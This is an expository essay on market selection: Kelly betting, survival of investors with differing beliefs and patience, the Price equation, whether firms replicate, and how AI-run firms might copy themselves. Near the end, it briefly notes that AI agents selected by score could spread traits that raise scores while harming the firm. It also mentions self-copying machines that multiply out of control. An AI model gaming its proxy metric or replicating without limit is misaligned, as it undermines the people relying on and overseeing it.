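Betting a larger share of wealth each time always raises average wealth, but a gambler who bets more than about 39 per cent will almost certainly lose nearly everything in the end. If two gamblers have different long-run growth rates, the gap between the logarithms of their wealth grows in proportion to the number of bets. Random variation in that gap grows only with the square root of the number of bets, so the slower gambler's share of their combined wealth tends to zero.

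In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace the Kelly rule of betting for the highest growth rate to a 1956 paper by J. L. Kelly. They credit Leo Breiman with showing in 1961 that maximising the expected logarithm of returns, rather than expected returns, gives the best chance of long-run survival.

### When investors set the odds

In a financial market, unlike a casino with fixed odds, the odds are prices, which depend on what other investors do. Blume and Easley work through a simple market with two possible outcomes. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days, at random. A rain ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and a dry ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. Every investor spends the same fraction of their wealth each day and splits the rest between the tickets according to their beliefs, which is the Kelly rule for this market.

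Ann correctly believes that the chance of rain is 60 per cent, while Ben believes it is 50. The price of a rain ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so if they start out equally rich, a ticket costs 55 cents. If it rains, Ann's share of their combined wealth rises to 54.5 per cent, and if it stays dry, it falls to 44.4 per cent. Over many days, Ann's wealth grows by about 2 per cent a day relative to Ben's. As Ann becomes richer, the price approaches the correct 60 cents. Blume and Easley point out that the wealth shares change exactly as a statistician following Bayes' rule would revise the probabilities of two competing forecasts.

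Prices become accurate here only because Ann is accurate. Suppose Carl, who thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent, trades in Ann's place. If Carl and Ben are equally rich, their errors cancel and the price is exactly right. But Carl's error is slightly more costly than Ben's, so Ben eventually owns almost everything and the price settles at 50 cents. The difference is so small that luck could hide it for decades. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate investor, it loses any accuracy that came from opposite biases cancelling out.

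An investor with accurate beliefs may still fail to survive if her tastes lead her to bet differently from the Kelly rule. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on the coin with the 60 per cent chance. Ann knows the true chance but dislikes risk, so the best bet by her own standards is 10 per cent of her wealth. Ben wrongly believes the chance is 62 per cent and bets 24 per cent of his. Ann's wealth grows by 1.5 per cent a bet and Ben's by 1.9 per cent, so Ann's share of their combined wealth tends to zero.

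*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises a 1992 analysis of this problem by Blume and Easley. If everyone saves in the same way, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up owning everything. If no investor maximises this, the richest investors need not be the best forecasters.

### Patience and accuracy

The 1992 result took each investor's savings as given. Sandroni, and later Blume and Easley in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. They found that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, an investor's survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Blume and Easley's version also requires that the total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits. Under these conditions, attitudes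 to risk make no difference, so Ann could survive despite her caution.

Blume and Easley explain this by considering what people will trade over very long periods. Over 10,000 days, Ben expects about 5,000 days of rain and would consider 6,000 practically impossible, since it is 20 standard deviations away. He will therefore trade almost everything he would own after 6,000 rainy days for more wealth in the futures he expects. Ann is happy to make this trade, so when about 6,000 rainy days do come, she owns nearly everything.

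In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index. For investor $i$, it is

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - \sum_k \rho_k \ln\frac{\rho_k}{\rho_k^i}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the investor's discount factor, the value they place on consumption next period relative to this one. $\rho_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, and $\rho_k^i$ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero when the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

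| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance of rain | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 60% | −0.051 |
| Ben, as patient as Ann | 0.95 | 50% | −0.071 |
| Ben, more patient than Ann | 0.98 | 50% | −0.040 |

If they are equally patient, Ben's share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. If Ben's discount factor is above about 0.97, Ann's share shrinks towards zero instead, and the price of a rain ticket stays wrong forever. With logarithmic preferences, an investor spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of their wealth each period, so Ann spends 5 per cent and Ben, who is more patient, spends 2 per cent. Ben's mistake lowers his growth rate by about 2 percentage points, but his extra saving raises it by about 3. Spending matters here for much the same reason that withdrawals matter in a profit-maximising firm that is certain to fail, although Ann's wealth never reaches zero.

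An investor with the highest index may not survive if others share it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that when there are at least four possible outcomes, an investor who ties for the highest index still vanishes if the rivals' beliefs surround theirs. This can happen even to an investor whose beliefs are exactly right, if the rivals' greater patience makes up for their errors. The wealth of the remaining investors fluctuates indefinitely, and prices fluctuate with it.

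Suppose two equally patient investors both eventually learn the truth, but one starts with a model that has an extra unknown quantity to estimate. That investor vanishes, although very slowly. With logarithmic preferences, their relative wealth falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so a tenfold fall takes a hundredfold increase in time. Results that combine learning with differences in patience are less secure. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems on when such investors vanish. The index for fixed beliefs has a separate and much simpler proof.

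### Strategies that survive against anyone

Another group of economists studies investment strategies directly, without reference to preferences or beliefs. Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2008) survey this field in *Evolutionary Finance*. One of the field's main results concerns a strategy that keeps its share of wealth above some positive level whatever the other investors do.

For example, suppose investors put money into two orchards every year, and each orchard's crop is divided among its investors in proportion to what they put in. The total crop is always the same size, and one orchard supplies 60 per cent of it on average. The surviving strategy is to put 60 per cent of one's investment into that orchard and 40 per cent into the other. If other investors put too much into the bigger orchard, each dollar there earns less and each dollar in the smaller one earns more. An investor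 who keeps to the 60/40 split gains from their mistake, even without knowing how they invested.

*Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (Zhitlukhin, 2019) proves a general version of this result and shows that no rival's wealth can grow faster in the long run. However, everyone in the model invests the same fraction of their wealth. If investors could choose how much to withdraw, a less skilful investor who withdrew less could still overtake the one with the ideal split.

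### Where selection favours the wrong investor

Ann benefits from Ben's mistakes only if she can bet against them. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles the money invested in it, which Ben believes will triple it. Ben saves more than Ann because he expects a higher return. Nobody offers a bet on whether the asset will double or triple, so Ann cannot profit from Ben's error. Her share of their combined wealth falls from a half to about 2.5 per cent in nine periods. In a more complicated version of the example, making the missing bets available causes Ben's share to shrink towards zero instead.

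Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and they do not know which kinds of market protect investors like Ben. But the example does show that a mistake can help someone survive if it makes them save. An owner who overestimates a firm's prospects might likewise leave more money in it.

J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann gave a different reason in 1990 and 1991 why noise traders, who trade on worthless information, might survive. Their noise traders take more risk than sensible investors and so can earn higher average returns. Most do badly, but the economists argued that a lucky few could become rich enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth.

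Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many noise traders. For example, if gamblers in the coin bets each stake 40 per cent of their wealth, their average wealth grows by 8 per cent a bet. An infinite group would always include enough lucky winners to keep up that average. In any finite group, every member's wealth eventually shrinks relative to a Kelly bettor's, and so does the group's total. But a large group can be ahead for a long time first. The thousand firms that staked all their capital every year were ahead after ten years.

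The result about patience and accuracy may also fail if the economy keeps growing. Blume and Easley work out a case in which the survival index gains a term, $(1-\gamma_i)$ times the growth rate, where $\gamma_i$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to investor $i$. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent each period, and Ann and Ben both have a discount factor of 0.95. If $\gamma$ is 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, her index falls to −0.091 while his stays at −0.071, so Ann vanishes despite her better forecasts. She expects to be richer later, so she has less reason to save now.

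In these models, a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how readily they save more when returns look better. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013; final version published 2020) lets the two vary separately. An investor who has become poor relative to the rest of the market, and who believes the market has mispriced assets, will expect high returns on their own portfolio. If that makes them save enough, they can survive even though their beliefs are wrong. Optimists have a second advantage because they hold more of the risky assets, which pay higher returns on average.

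According to QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on this model, investors with different beliefs can both survive only if $\gamma > \rho$. Here $\gamma$ is their aversion to risk, and $\rho$ is low when they readily save more in response to higher returns. In an example worked out from the lecture's formulas, $\gamma$ is 5, $\rho$ is two-thirds and the economy's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An investor who overestimates average growth by half a percentage point will then coexist forever with one who estimates it correctly. An investor who overestimates it by only a fifth of a point will drive the accurate one out.

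### How long selection takes

Ann typically needs about 230 days to go from half of the combined wealth to 99 per cent, but few real investors can settle their disagreements every day. Suppose two investors follow the Kelly rule in a stock market whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and one overestimates the average return by 1 point. The difference between their long-run growth rates is

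$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.01}{0.16}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.2 per cent a year. On average, the mistaken investor takes about 350 years to lose half their wealth relative to the other. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also finds that selection is very slow in a model with realistic numbers.

Selection works faster when investors can be wrong about more assets. If the mistaken investor makes an error of the same size about each of a hundred unrelated assets, the losses add up, and their relative wealth halves in about three and a half years. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, estimate that an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years. Studies based on a single asset may therefore understate the strength of selection among people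 who pick stocks.

Selection may still be too slow to explain who owns what in most markets. Blume and Easley give the example of housing in Ithaca, New York, where houses sell so rarely that buyers may learn from one another faster than trading can redistribute their wealth. A family that buys three houses in a lifetime makes too few trades for selection to remove bad judgement.

### From wealth to numbers of copies

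The mathematics of compounding also applies to numbers of descendants. Norman shows that, under conditions that include logarithmic preferences, investors' shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how each type's share of a population changes. Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo developed a model of reproduction with the same structure in papers from 2011 and 2012. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) restates their model, then extends it to lineages of AI systems.

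Each individual in the model lives for one period, chooses between two actions, leaves copies of itself and dies. It inherits only the probability of choosing each action. Suppose a bold action yields two copies in 90 per cent of periods and none in the rest, while a cautious action always yields one. In a bad period, everyone who chose the bold action leaves no copies.

A bold individual leaves 1.8 copies on average, so an all-bold lineage has the highest expected numbers. It also dies out in the first bad period. Its chance of lasting 20 periods is about 12 per cent, and its chance of lasting 100 is less than 0.003 per cent. An all-cautious lineage never dies out, but never grows either. If a fraction $f$ of a large lineage is bold, it grows by a factor of $1+f$ in good periods and shrinks to $1-f$ of its size in bad ones, so its long-run growth rate is

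$$0.9\ln(1+f) + 0.1\ln(1-f).$$

This is the Kelly formula with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and its maximum is at $f = 0.8$. A lineage that is 20 per cent cautious grows by about 45 per cent a period in the long run and eventually outnumbers any lineage with a different mix. Its cautious members leave fewer copies on average than its bold ones, but only the cautious ones survive a bad period.

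The mix is best only because the bold members fail together. If each faced a separate 10 per cent risk, a large all-bold lineage would grow by about 80 per cent every period and be very unlikely to die out, while the mixed lineage would grow by only 64 per cent. Selection therefore favours the highest expected number of copies when risks are independent and a mixture when they are shared.

### When everyone takes the safest option

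People who reason well and have the same information tend to reach the same conclusion, which can expose them all to the same risk. Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, imagines passengers choosing between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. The rational passengers all board the well-maintained ferry, which is more likely to arrive, while irrational passengers end up on both. But if the well-maintained ferry sinks and the leaking one stays afloat, the only survivors are irrational.

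In Kuhle's formal model, agents repeatedly choose between two technologies, and everyone who picks the wrong one disappears. Technology A is right more than half the time, say 60 per cent. Rational agents always choose A, so they all disappear the first time B is right. Among agents who choose at random, some survive each period because some choose A and others choose B.

Kuhle finds the same pattern among fund managers whose funds close if returns fall below a minimum. The safest choice for each manager is to spread the money over every asset, so all rational managers hold the same portfolio, and a severe enough crash closes all their funds. Managers who each bet everything on one random asset are more likely to fail individually, but a few will survive the crash because they picked an asset that rose.

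As with the noise traders, the result depends on having infinitely many agents. Kuhle's agents leave no copies, so every group shrinks. If a million agents each choose A with 60 per cent probability, typically only one or so is left after 20 periods. They outlast the rational agents but eventually die out too. The argument is stronger if survivors multiply. If each survivor leaves two copies, the agents who choose A 60 per cent of the time grow by about 2 per cent a period, the same rate as the gambler who bets 20 per cent at even odds, while agents who always choose A are like the gambler who bets everything.

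Kuhle calls an agent rational if it maximises its own chance of survival. An agent that cared about its lineage would sometimes choose B, just as a family that wanted someone to carry on its name would split up between the ferries. The model therefore gives more reason to think that the safest choice for an individual can endanger a group of identical individuals than to think that selection favours bad reasoning.

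Diversity helps a lineage only if its members pass on the tendency to be cautious one time in five. If cautious parents produced only cautious copies and bold parents only bold ones, the lineage would split in two. The bold branch would die out in the first bad period, and the cautious branch would never grow.

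## Whether organisations copy themselves well enough to evolve

In Lo and Zhao's model of reproduction, every copy inherits its parent's exact chance of acting boldly. Bakeries have no such mechanism. When one closes, whoever opens another may know nothing about the bakeries that lasted. How far market selection can go therefore depends on how closely new firms resemble the survivors.

### Winnowing and cumulative evolution

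Suppose a trade has 1,000 firms, half of them cautious and half bold. Each year, 5 per cent of the cautious firms and 15 per cent of the bold ones fail, and a new firm replaces each one that closes. If founders ignore the existing firms and start cautious and bold ones in equal numbers, the cautious share rises to 75 per cent and stays there. At that point, 37 or 38 firms of each kind fail every year and the same number of each kind open, so competition can continue for centuries without eliminating the bold firms.

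If each founder instead copies a survivor picked at random, the ratio of cautious to bold firms grows by about 12 per cent a year, and the cautious share approaches 100 per cent.

| Years | Cautious share if founders ignore existing firms | Cautious share if founders copy survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 75% |
| 20 | 72% | 90% |
| 40 | 75% | 99% |
| 100 | 75% | almost 100% |

Evolution can be cumulative when founders copy surviving firms, because new firms begin with whatever helped the old ones last and may add to it. If founders ignore existing firms, failure still removes more bold firms than cautious ones, but each founder starts from scratch.

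In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) similarly distinguish subset selection, in which some members of a population disappear and the rest carry on, from generative selection, in which the survivors also produce imperfect copies of themselves. Subset selection uses up variety, so it must eventually stop. If nobody replaced the failed firms in the example, the cautious share would still rise, but only about three of the thousand firms would be left after a century. Hodgson and Knudsen add that neither process necessarily improves anything, since a dictator could close the most efficient firms.

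Cautious firms can still predominate when copying is imperfect. Their share settles at about 95 per cent if one new firm in ten turns out to be the opposite kind from the firm its founder copied, and at about 87 per cent if one in four does. But caution is a single trait, and most businesses depend on many. If a bakery needs twenty practices to succeed and a founder has a 90 per cent chance of copying each one correctly, only about 12 per cent of copies will have all twenty.

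### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a way to separate the effect of who survives from the effect of how well their successors resemble them. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes Price's equation as

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

In the example, let $z$ be 1 for a cautious firm and 0 for a bold one, so that the average, $\bar{z}$, is the share of firms that are cautious. A firm's fitness, $w$, is the number of firms that derive from it a year later, including the firm itself if it is still open. The number of firms stays constant, so average fitness, $\bar{w}$, is 1.

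The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, measures selection and is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The other term on the right measures transmission. It is the average difference in the trait between successors and the firms they derive from, weighted by the number of successors each firm leaves. A trait therefore becomes more common if the firms that have it leave more successors, unless those successors lose it.

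When founders copy survivors faithfully, the transmission term is zero, and selection raises the cautious share by 2.8 percentage points in the first year. If instead each founder trains at a surviving firm but tosses a coin to choose between caution and boldness, selection still adds 2.8 points, but transmission subtracts 0.3. Once the cautious share reaches 75 per cent, selection adds 2 points a year and transmission subtracts 2, so the share stops rising.

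The Price equation is always true, which some critics count against it. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it a tautology, and other critics have compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the word "tautology", and believes he was the first to apply it to the equation, but argues that rearranging a quantity can reveal things that were hard to see. The equation cannot predict which firms will last, and it needs further assumptions to follow a population for more than one step. A researcher studying an industry can use it as a reminder to measure how much new firms resemble old ones, as well as which firms close.

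Frank takes a test of whether selection can build anything from the biologist George Williams, who compared the strength of selection with the rate at which information decays in copying. Suppose a useful practice disappears from a fraction $\mu$ of bakeries each year, and bakeries without it leave a fraction $s$ fewer successors. The share of bakeries that lack the practice then settles at

$$q = \frac{\mu}{s}.$$

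If 1 per cent of bakeries forget the practice each year and those without it leave 10 per cent fewer successors, a tenth of bakeries will lack it. If 10 per cent or more forget it each year, the practice dies out, even though bakeries that have it still do better.

The balance also depends on how often firms fail and how often they lose know-how. A bakery can fail only once, but it may change managers every few years and staff every few months, and some know-how can be lost at each change.

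### Yudkowsky's argument that corporations barely evolve

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that competition, limited resources and occasional offspring are not enough to produce evolution. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new companies, and die. But much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off cannot copy them. If companies hardly resemble their ancestors from four generations earlier, the effects of any selection before then have been lost.

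DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a useful gene can last long enough for other genes to build on it. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage spreads through a population in 768 generations. If a generation of firms lasted 20 years, 768 generations would take about 15,000 years, and Yudkowsky estimates that corporations have had ten generations at most.

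Yudkowsky compares corporations to stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so the visible stars are a selected group. But a long-lived star does not pass on its longevity to new stars, and nobody expects to find complex machinery inside stars that keeps them burning.

Corporations do contain complex machinery, which Yudkowsky attributes mainly to human design. If half of all firms go bankrupt, a firm's survival provides one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Surviving five such rounds provides five bits, enough to pick one plan out of 32. But a plan that involves a hundred yes-or-no decisions has more than $10^{30}$ possible versions. A few rounds of bankruptcy could not have found a good one among so many, so people must have worked most of it out.

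This is convincing for something as elaborate as an accounting system. It is less damaging to the market selection argument, which only needs simple, existing traits to become more common. A payout barrier is a single number that a founder can easily copy. Selection among firms can also be much stronger than in Yudkowsky's example. In the trade with 1,000 firms, copying raised the share of cautious firms from half to 99 per cent in about 40 years. Dutta and Radner's long-lived firms come to outnumber profit-maximisers without any firm copying another.

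### Routines as a form of inheritance

Firms may pass on less than organisms do, but they do pass on routines, which Nelson and Winter treat as the counterpart of genes in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Routines contain much of what a firm knows how to do, and a lot of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it fully. Routines therefore tend to persist, and other firms find them hard to copy exactly. When a firm does badly, it searches for new routines, which Nelson and Winter liken to mutation.

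Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, examine whether routines replicate. They count something as replication only if the original helps cause the copy, resembles it, supplies the information that makes the two alike, and gives rise to at least one additional example. They conclude that routines meet these conditions. They define a routine as a capacity rather than a behaviour, so a bakery still has its routine for making dough on Sundays, when it is closed. Employees and consultants carry routines from one firm to another, and sometimes a government or trade association requires firms to adopt them.

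People mostly learn routines by watching one another, so they may copy accidents along with the useful parts. If a baker kneads with one arm because of a sore shoulder, an apprentice may copy this and knead that way for years. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines are much less durable than genes and that firms copy them much less accurately. They regard it as an open empirical question whether routines replicate well enough for selection to work on them.

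Hodgson and Knudsen argue more broadly that Darwin's principles apply to anything with variation, inheritance and selection, whatever the mechanism. Penrose's objection that firms are not organisms has less force here, because the argument does not depend on firms resembling organisms. But the principles explain little without a detailed account of the mechanism, which Hodgson and Knudsen say each science has to provide for itself.

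In their account, the firm corresponds to the organism, and its fate largely decides the fate of its routines. But routines can outlast the firm. If a bakery fails and its head baker joins a competitor, the bakery's best recipe may survive, but so may the wasteful habits that ruined it. When staff carry routines out of failing firms, bankruptcy eliminates fewer of the routines, even if it still reliably eliminates the firms.

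Imitation can also be slow. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that companies would copy one another's successful ideas. Another replied with the example of W. Edwards Deming, who promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers for decades. This reader said few had adopted it even after the government created a national quality award in 1987.

### Firms that resist change

Selection also works only if each firm stays much the same from year to year. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection produces this stability, because it favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. As Kelly and Amburgey (1991) explain the reasoning, formal goals and standard routines allow an organisation to reproduce its structure day after day, which makes it reliable and accountable. The same stability makes it resist change,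 which is called structural inertia. Older and larger organisations have more inertia, and attempts to change an organisation's core make failure more likely.

This supports one premise of the market selection argument, that successful firms keep behaving in the same way as they grow, but it doesn't show that new firms inherit anything. A bakery may make the same bread in the same way for 50 years without any new firm copying it. Inertia preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If firms cannot change, an industry can improve only when better firms replace failing ones, so the quality of the replacements matters even more.

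### Franchises and spin-offs

Franchising is the closest ordinary business comes to reproduction. A headquarters develops a template for an outlet, and other people pay to run copies of it. Many managers believe a copy should adapt to local conditions, while others think it should follow the template precisely. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, 2012) tested these views on a large sample of franchise outlets over time and linked inaccurate copying with failure.

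A plausible reason an exact copy might do better even in a very different town is that nobody knows precisely which features make the original outlet successful. An owner who changes one may remove something important without realising it.

However, a franchise can copy its outlets accurately without the outlets evolving. Each new outlet follows the headquarters' template rather than copying the nearest successful outlet. If a franchisee finds a better way to store flour, the improvement doesn't spread unless the headquarters adopts it. Yudkowsky describes a similar way to stop tiny self-copying machines from evolving. Each machine would pass on the original encrypted instructions, so its offspring would not inherit mistakes in its construction. In franchising, the chain is more likely to evolve than the outlet, but there are far fewer chains than outlets, and chains fail less often.

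A spin-off may resemble its parent company less than a franchise outlet resembles its franchisor. When a bakery chain spins off its delivery division, the new company is a piece of the old one, not a copy. Yudkowsky accepts that a parent can influence a spin-off's character but thinks this falls far short of genetic inheritance. Firms started by former employees may be closer copies, since the founders bring the routines they know, although they may also have left because they wanted to do things differently.

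### Why excellent companies do not clone themselves

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks why today's firms are not all descendants of a single superb company from 50 years ago. Firms differ greatly in efficiency, the differences last for a long time, and weak firms go bankrupt. Branwen concludes that evolution also requires replication, which firms lack because they consist of people, and nobody can copy people. Large companies struggle even to preserve their own culture as they grow, let alone give it to a new firm.

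Branwen says that, new technology aside, the average company seems little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, and that the Medici bank had much the same problems 500 years ago as banks have today. This is hard to assess without deciding what counts as technology. Hodgson and Knudsen include accounting conventions, management procedures and the organisation of large companies into divisions among the things that have spread between firms. If these are technologies, Branwen's comparison leaves out much of what companies have learned from one another, and practices may have evolved considerably even if companies have not.

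### Slow selection outside, fast planning inside

If companies barely evolve, something else must explain their competence, and Branwen argues that it is planning. Markets compare offers and set prices, but someone has to think of the offers first. Managers and computers do this inside companies, and they can plan far faster than markets can select.

Bankruptcy alone would provide very little information about which decisions were good. A company makes millions or billions of decisions, and whether it survives is only one bit of information about them. If it fails, the cause might be the wrong accountant, a badly chosen city or a war, and nobody can tell which from the failure alone. Many companies would have to try many different things before good decisions became noticeably more common among the survivors.

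Branwen therefore describes companies as learning at two levels. People inside a company respond quickly to measures such as the number of daily customers, while the market slowly removes companies whose measures were misleading. For example, if a bakery pays its managers for each loaf sold, they may increase sales by charging less than the bread costs to make. Sales then rise every week until the bakery runs out of money. Branwen notes that a large company such as the American retailer Sears can take decades to fail, so a bad measure can go uncorrected for a long time.

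AI researchers have used the same arrangement deliberately. Branwen describes a DeepMind experiment in which 30 AI agents learned to play capture the flag in teams. During each game, an agent learned from points, which came often but could mislead it, since a player can collect points while the team loses. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced the agents that had won less with altered copies of those that had won more. Wins came too rarely to teach an agent much by themselves, but selecting for wins limited how far the points could mislead the agents.

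Bankruptcy tests only whether a company can pay its bills, although Branwen treats profit as the market's test. Bankruptcy is also a slow test, and it will not push a company towards profit if the company plans well and never has to satisfy investors.

### Copying a firm run by AI

Near the end of the essay, Branwen suggests that as companies turn into software, they may begin to copy themselves precisely and evolve large gains in efficiency. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, develops this idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel's essay is about automated organisations, whose managers and workers are all AI systems, and assumes that AI can do nearly anything a person can. Patel gives a 25 per cent chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

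A company that wants more top engineers has to find or train them. With AI, it could make as many copies of its best engineer as its computing budget allowed, each with the original's skills and judgement. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. The copies would report what they learned to a central version, which could pass it on to the rest.

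Patel thinks the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones is how readily AI firms could evolve. If one AI team were exceptionally good at starting hardware companies, an investor could run a hundred copies of it in a hundred industries. AI firms might also grow much larger, since copies of the same mind would be easier to coordinate. Like Branwen, Patel expects even an excellent planner to need correction by the market, and so doubts that one firm would inevitably take over the whole economy.

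There could be selection inside these firms too. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, extends the Price equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents. His version has separate terms for selection between firms, among the people in each firm and among its AI agents, along with terms for the effects that people and AI agents have on each other. Suppose a firm reviews its agents every day and runs more copies of those that score best. The mix of agents could change completely long before the firm faced any risk of bankruptcy. Frank's analysis of timescales implies that the traits that spread would mostly be those that raised an agent's score, even if they made the firm less likely to last. (Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will shape AI systems in dangerous ways, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute.)

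### What a copy does not receive

An automated organisation could easily copy the parts of itself that are files, including its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), its prompts (the written instructions given to a model), and its procedures and records. In experiments, some agents pass their prompts to their copies. A company that rents its models does not hold the weights, but it can rent the same models for the copy.

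Copying a business's files leaves out much of the business. If an automated bakery chain gave a new company its recipes, order history and every instruction its managers follow, the new company would still have no customers.

| What the original has | What the copy gets |
|---|---|
| Weights, prompts and procedures | An exact duplicate |
| Records | An exact duplicate, but about the original's customers and suppliers |
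| Customers | None, unless it takes some from the original or finds its own |
| Licences | Usually none, because an authority grants each one to a particular business |
| Sites | None, since two bakeries cannot occupy the same corner |
| Reputation | Some, if it uses the same name, in which case a scandal at either can hurt both |

Copying a firm may also reduce the value of what the original has. If a copy of a bakery opens in the same town, the two will compete and the price of bread will fall. Software can therefore reproduce a firm's abilities much more easily than its earnings.

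It also matters who can copy a company. Patel expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable once labour is cheap to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AI systems with the same skills, but it could not obtain Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it without stealing them. If a company can copy itself but its rivals cannot copy it, differences between companies may grow. By contrast, Dutta and Radner's exception assumes that anyone can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

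A copy also needs capital, which its parent or new investors must provide. Suppose a bakery chain that pays out none of its profit gives half of its $5.74 million reserve to an exact copy in another country, and each chain then has the same average earnings and variation as the original. The original had about a 94 per cent chance of never failing, but each chain with half the reserve has only a 76 per cent chance. If their good and bad years are independent, the chance that at least one never fails is still 94 per cent. If the same shocks always hit both, they fail together and that chance falls to 76 per cent. Two chains with identical managers are more likely to fail together, like Kuhle's rational passengers on their single ferry.

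### When copies are perfect

Evolution needs accurate copying to preserve improvements, but if every copy is exact, no new improvements appear. Selection stops once all firms are identical, because the trait no longer varies and its covariance with fitness in the Price equation is zero. Some firms may still fail through bad luck, but their replacements will be the same. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that generative selection can continue indefinitely because copying errors keep supplying new variety.

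Yudkowsky's self-copying machines have the same limitation. Their instructions would be encrypted so that any error scrambled them completely, which would prevent a slightly altered machine from reproducing. Even if some other kind of error spread, it would matter little unless it substantially changed how fast the machines copied themselves. Yudkowsky imagines a fault that lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, a difference so small that selection would have almost no effect.

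The managers of an automated organisation could create variety deliberately, by changing a prompt in one copy, comparing the results and giving the better version to all the others. Human companies already get most of their complexity from design, according to Yudkowsky. But they often lose good designs when people leave or a new branch misunderstands the designs. Accurate copying would preserve them and could make improvement much faster than random mutation or human imitation. It would also make a harmful change easy to spread if the managers compared results over too short a time to notice the harm.

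Selection can change a population quickly even if no new types appear, as long as more than one type exists at the start. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of self-copying machines with a circuit that tells them when to stop. If the circuit is faulty in one machine and its offspring inherit the fault, its descendants can multiply out of control without evolving anything complex. The same could happen among organisations. If one automated organisation in a thousand belongs to a type whose numbers double each month relative to the others, that type will make up about half of the population after ten months.

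## What company records and experiments with people show

Only firms run by people have a record long enough to compare with these models, and that record is patchy. Statistical offices know what a factory makes and roughly when it closes, but they seldom know how much the owner took out of the business and never know what the owner was aiming for. Researchers who use this kind of data therefore measure earnings and report them as profitability.

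### Which factories close

In most countries and industries that economists have studied, more productive factories are more likely to stay open. Selection depends on their advantage persisting from year to year, which it does, though it shrinks. A bakery that is 20 per cent more productive than its competitors this year will typically be 12 to 16 per cent more productive next year.

Most studies measure productivity as revenue divided by the labour, materials and machinery a factory uses. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker each day and sells them at $2, while another makes 100 and sells them at $2.60. The second bakery brings in $260 per worker and the first $240, so the second looks more productive even though it makes fewer loaves per worker.

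Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, used American census records from 1977 to 1997 to measure each factory's prices separately from its physical productivity, meaning output per unit of input. They studied eleven products that vary little in quality, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete, roasted coffee and ice. The census recorded quantities as well as revenue for these products, so they could calculate both.

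One study found that physically productive factories tend to charge less, while factories with high revenue productivity tend to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and underestimated both. A typical difference in demand between factories changes the chance of closing several times as much as a typical difference in physical productivity.

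Foster and colleagues found that new factories were at least as efficient as older ones and charged lower prices. New factories are small because few customers buy from them yet. A new bakery may therefore close even if it makes bread more efficiently than any other in town, while an established bakery that wastes flour may keep its customers for years.

This supports one premise of the market selection argument, that firms which earn less are more likely to close. It does not show that the survivors earn as much as they could, because Alchian's weaker claim, that a firm only has to do better than its competitors, predicts the same pattern.

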